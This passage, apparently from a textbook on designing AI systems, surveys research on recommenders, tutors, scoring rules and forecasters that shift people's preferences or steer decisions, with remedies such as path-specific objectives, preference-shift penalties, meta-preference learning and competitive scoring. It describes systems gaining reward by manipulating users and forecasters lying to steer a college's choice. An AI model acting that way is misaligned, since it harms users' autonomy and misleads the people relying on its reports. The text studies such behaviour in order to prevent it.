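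People can also change when a system isn't rewarded for changing them, as the college's students did under ordinary retraining. The paper therefore also requires the blocked state to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it much. It compares such a state to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet. In the paper's simulation of a recommender system, users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations changed those tastes somewhat.

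### Comparing people with how they would have changed anyway

A designer who worries about side effects can penalize a system for changing users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on users' past choices and use it to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They compare this prediction with "natural" change, which would ideally be how preferences would develop if users could see and take in everything on offer. Since nobody can observe this, they instead use the preferences users would develop with random recommendations.

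Their objective adds three scores with equal weight: how well the recommended items match the preferences users have at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. The table compares a recommender trained on all three scores with one trained only on the first, both over a long period.

| How well the items suit | Trained on current appeal alone | Trained on all three scores |
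|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalties lowered the score for appeal to current preferences, which stands for engagement here, by about 30%. That is a large loss for a company that depends on engagement, although the paper calls it slight. The other two scores rose sharply, but the training rewarded those scores, so the rise doesn't show that users were better off. The users were also simulated, in a setting where a recommender could gain by shifting their tastes. The method worked almost as well when the program trained on a learned model of the users instead of the users themselves. This finding is more useful, because a real designer can see people's choices but not their preferences, and so would have to train on a learned model too.

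The choice of baseline is contestable because users without the app wouldn't get random recommendations. They might ask their friends or use a rival app. Natural change can also be bad. If a man's friends are drawing him into gambling, the penalty counts against a recommender that leads him away from it. A designer can also pick a flattering baseline, much as the second insurer raised its ordinary price before advertising a discount. A company that compares its new feed with last year's will find little change if last year's feed had already made people compulsive users.

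### A tutor whose purpose is to change beliefs

Suppose a school buys a math tutoring program that is rewarded for raising pupils' homework marks. One pupil thinks that 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7, because she adds the tops and then the bottoms. The tutor is there to change that belief. If the designer stops the tutor from earning reward through any effect on her beliefs, a good explanation earns it nothing, and the main way left to earn reward is to give her the answers. If the designer instead penalizes the tutor for any departure from how she would have developed without it, the penalty applies to everything she learns from it.

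So removing every incentive to influence people can't be a general answer. The school needs to separate the influence it wants from the rest. Suppose the reward also includes pupils' ratings of how much they have learned. The tutor can raise these by teaching, or by telling all the pupils that they are brilliant. The designer could stop rewarding increases that come through pupils' opinion of their own ability, and keep rewarding those that come through what they can do on new problems. The designer could also change the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) suggests comparing an educational system with a human tutor. The program would then lose points only for changing pupils in ways that a human tutor wouldn't, although the school would still have to decide which tutor to use as the standard.

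### Adding the interests of the people scored

Instead of listing forbidden influences, a designer can give weight to how people fare. Levanon and Rosenfeld do this for scoring rules by minimizing

errors + λR

where R measures harm to subjects and λ sets how much it counts. They offer three versions of R. In the formulas, x* is a person's best response, h is the verdict (+1 or −1), f is the score measured from the pass mark, and s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

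- Utility: R = −Σ [h(x*) − c(x, x*)]. This rewards rules that leave people with good verdicts at low cost.
- Social burden: R = Σ min c(x, x′), which adds up the burden on qualified people instead of averaging it.
- Recourse: R = Σ s(−f(x)) × s(−f(x*)). *Recourse* means that someone who is refused can reverse the decision by a reasonable effort.

The recourse formula multiplies two numbers, one for a person's current score and one for her score after she responds. Each is close to 1 for scores far below the pass mark and close to 0 for scores far above it. Someone who is 2 points below the mark and can't raise her score adds 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.78. If she can raise it exactly to the mark, she adds only 0.88 × 0.5, or 0.44.

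Levanon and Rosenfeld tried many values of λ on data about credit card defaults. For all three measures, a small λ produced a large improvement for subjects with little or no loss of accuracy. People's responses were simulated, but the result has a plausible explanation: several rules can be about equally accurate while differing greatly in how much they burden people, and a program that counts only errors doesn't favor the less burdensome ones.

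How much a designer can gain this way depends on how many such rules exist. In the example with one group just above zero and one just below, any positive weight λ on social burden moves the pass mark to the lowest level that is still accurate, where the burden is still about 1.8. If the program minimizes the share of wrong verdicts plus λ times the average burden, it keeps this mark until λ reaches about 0.28 (0.5 ÷ 1.8). Beyond that, it drops the mark to the bottom and accepts everyone.

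The recourse term counts a qualified person as a success even if she spends 1.9 to get a loan worth 2. The utility term can reward lending to people who will default. More seriously, it takes the value of a loan from the response model. If the lender assumes that anyone who accepts a loan benefits from it, the utility term counts every loan a tired borrower takes at night as a gain for her. These terms can therefore repair a rule that requires too much of people without misleading them, but not one that works by getting them to misjudge their own interests.

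A different addition rewards improvement. Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, minimize

P(wrong verdict if people only game) + λ × P(refusal if people only improve)

For the lender, the first part is calculated as if applicants moved debt to store cards but paid none of it off, and the second as if they paid debt off but hid none. A rule that checks store cards does well on both. In tests on simulated and real data, the method was about as accurate as existing ones and led to more improvement and less gaming. But a very large λ makes the program accept everyone. The designer must also first sort the features into those that people can improve, those they can only game and those they can't change, which requires causal knowledge that designers often lack. Chen and colleagues treat features with unknown effects as open to gaming, which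 is safer than wrongly treating them as improvable.

### Asking people which changes they want

None of these additions takes into account how people want to change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) criticize both path-specific objectives and natural-change baselines for ignoring that users welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. They propose learning people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their preferences. For example, a user may love gambling videos but wish she didn't, or wish she liked mushrooms. A system that could predict its effect on her would ask for her consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers before they watch. It could also show her what it has inferred about her tastes, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let her correct it.

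How a system changes people's preferences matters as well as what those preferences become. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible preference change from manipulation and draws attention to people's preferences about how their preferences change. A pupil might be glad if solving puzzles led her to like math, but not if her tutor got her to like it by falsely telling her that her classmates were laughing at her.

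The lender could apply this to its streak counter by asking users whether they want help opening the app every day, turning the counter on only for those who say yes, and asking them a month later whether they are glad of it. Asking beforehand protects people from changes they would never have agreed to, but they may refuse something they would have come to value. Asking afterward corrects for that, but the change may have altered the standards they use to judge it.

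This remedy has less evidence behind it than the others, since these papers make proposals without testing them on users. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they concede that a system might learn to shift these too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that systems trained on human judgments often rely on a single snapshot, although people's preferences may shift over time. A designer should therefore ask users more than once, and could also put the same questions to a random group who never had the counter. If people who have used the counter approve of it far more than that group does, they may have discovered its value, or it may have changed what they value. The designer should find out which before relying on their approval.

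### Objectives for people whose preferences can change

The same difficulty arises for any system that can change the preferences people use to judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives for such systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and find that each either allows objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

In the paper's main example, an app can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would currently rate being shown one at −100. But seeing one would make him a believer, and he would then rate each further one at +100. For simplicity, we can assume he always rates doing nothing at 0.

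One candidate, *real-time reward*, adds up the ratings that Bob gives at each moment:

maximize E[Σ R_θt(a_t)]

Here a_t is what the app does at step t, θt is Bob's state of mind at that step, and R is his rating. With this objective, the app converts Bob, because showing him three conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing scores 0. Using his rating at each step seems reasonable, though, because the Bob of that step is the one who lives through it. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over a long period have much the same objective.

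Another candidate, which the paper calls *ParetoUD*, allows a plan π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

where EU_θ is the plan's expected total as rated in state of mind θ. Among the permitted plans, the app picks one that it can't improve for any θ without making it worse for another. Bob as he is now rates the three conspiracy theories at −300 in total, so the app leaves him alone.

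That is the right result for Bob, but the same numbers could describe a pupil who hates the idea of math lessons and would love them after the first one. A system optimizing real-time reward would give her the lessons, while one optimizing ParetoUD would withhold them. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally that the same mathematics with a different story can make the influence seem desirable. Because the ratings are identical in both cases, no objective that depends only on them can lead a system to protect Bob and also teach the pupil.

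Going by people's original preferences causes other problems. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man badly wants to be a poet. An assistant that goes by this original preference pushes him into becoming one and keeps him at it even after he finds that he hates the life.

Making a system look less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent manipulation either. An app that optimizes over only two steps gains nothing by converting Bob, because −100 and +100 cancel out. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and reduces users' trust later, so a short-sighted recommender chooses it when a far-sighted one might not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

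Kanwal and Tran reply that in practice ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within several limits. The person, looking back at the end, should not much regret what happened. The system may move her preferences only so far and so fast from a baseline, and it may not make the factual beliefs behind them less accurate.

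These limits distinguish the two cases. Bob the believer has no regrets, so the first limit doesn't protect him, but the third does if the theories are false. The math lessons correct the pupil's mistakes, and she is glad of them afterward. The limits work because they use information missing from the ratings, namely whether the beliefs are true. They offer less protection when no false belief is involved, as when an app gives someone a taste for gambling that he doesn't regret. Only the cap is likely to prevent that, and Kanwal and Tran leave designers to choose the size of the cap, the baseline and the way of measuring change. They describe these choices as partly moral and haven't yet tested the limits in an experiment.

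### Forecasters who influence decisions

People use forecasts to decide what to do, so a forecaster can't avoid influencing them. One remedy is to ask for *conditional predictions*, which say what would happen under each option. Suppose the college can offer students either weekly tutoring or a printed guide. It asks a forecaster how many would finish with each, then chooses the better option. If the forecast affects students only through this choice, it can no longer make itself true or false.

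But the forecaster can now gain by steering the choice. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm, which also fits the college. Suppose that 50% of students would finish with tutoring and 25% with the guide. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it is honest, the college chooses tutoring and the expected score is

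0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69

If it claims that only 20% would finish with tutoring, the college chooses the guide. The forecaster was honest about the guide, so it expects

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56

The lie pays because failure with the guide is easier to predict, and the college never discovers it because it never tries tutoring.

Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete, with each receiving its own score minus the average score of the others. Two honest forecasters both get 0 whichever option the college picks, so neither benefits from an option that is easier to predict. The college also agrees to believe the more hopeful forecast for each option. If one forecaster claims 20% for tutoring and the other truthfully says 50%, the college chooses tutoring. The liar's expected score is then 0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.8 = −0.92, and its rival's is −0.69. After subtraction,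 the liar gets −0.22 and its rival gets +0.22.

Hudson proves that under these rules, whenever no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, the college picks the best option and gets honest forecasts for it. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can guarantee this. In a small simulation with eight options, forecasters without competition became better at predicting the options that users chose but worse at predicting the options overall, and their users' gains leveled off early. Competition prevented this, and it also reduced steering in forecasters that had already learned to steer. When two different predictions from the same model competed, steering decreased faster and further than when Hudson stopped the gradient through the user's decision.

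The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and the experiments test settings far simpler than a real college. The options also have to be specific enough that a forecast can't change what happens after the choice. Hudson imagines a professor who asks only which restaurant to choose for lunch. A forecast that she won't enjoy her meal could come true by leading her to order something cheap. Likewise, the college's forecasts could directly encourage or discourage any students who saw them. Competition also doesn't protect the people affected by a decision, only the person who makes it, so a lender could still use honest forecasts to find the screen that makes parents feel guiltiest.

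### Choosing a remedy

The test that a design failed usually narrows the choice.

1. If a feature relies on a lie or breaks the law, remove it first. Then find out what produced it.
2. If the objective rewards changing people and the designer has no good reason to change them, block that path in training, A/B tests and release decisions. For a forecaster, use conditional predictions and competitive scoring.
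3. If changing people is the purpose, as with the math tutor, block or penalize only the methods that bypass their reasoning, and ask them before and after which changes they endorse. Disclosure may be enough for an influence that works only while it is hidden.
4. If the fault lies in the purpose, the terms or the freedom to refuse, change those directly. The second insurer should bring its ordinary price back down to 1,000, unless its costs justify the increase.
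5. If people game the score, or pay heavily without improving, change the features it uses or add a term for improvement or social burden.
6. If nobody intended the influence, also change the procedure that let it through, for example by having someone review each winning version before release.

The designer should then repeat all the tests, preferably with a control group, because a system may replace a blocked tactic with a different one, as the booking model did.
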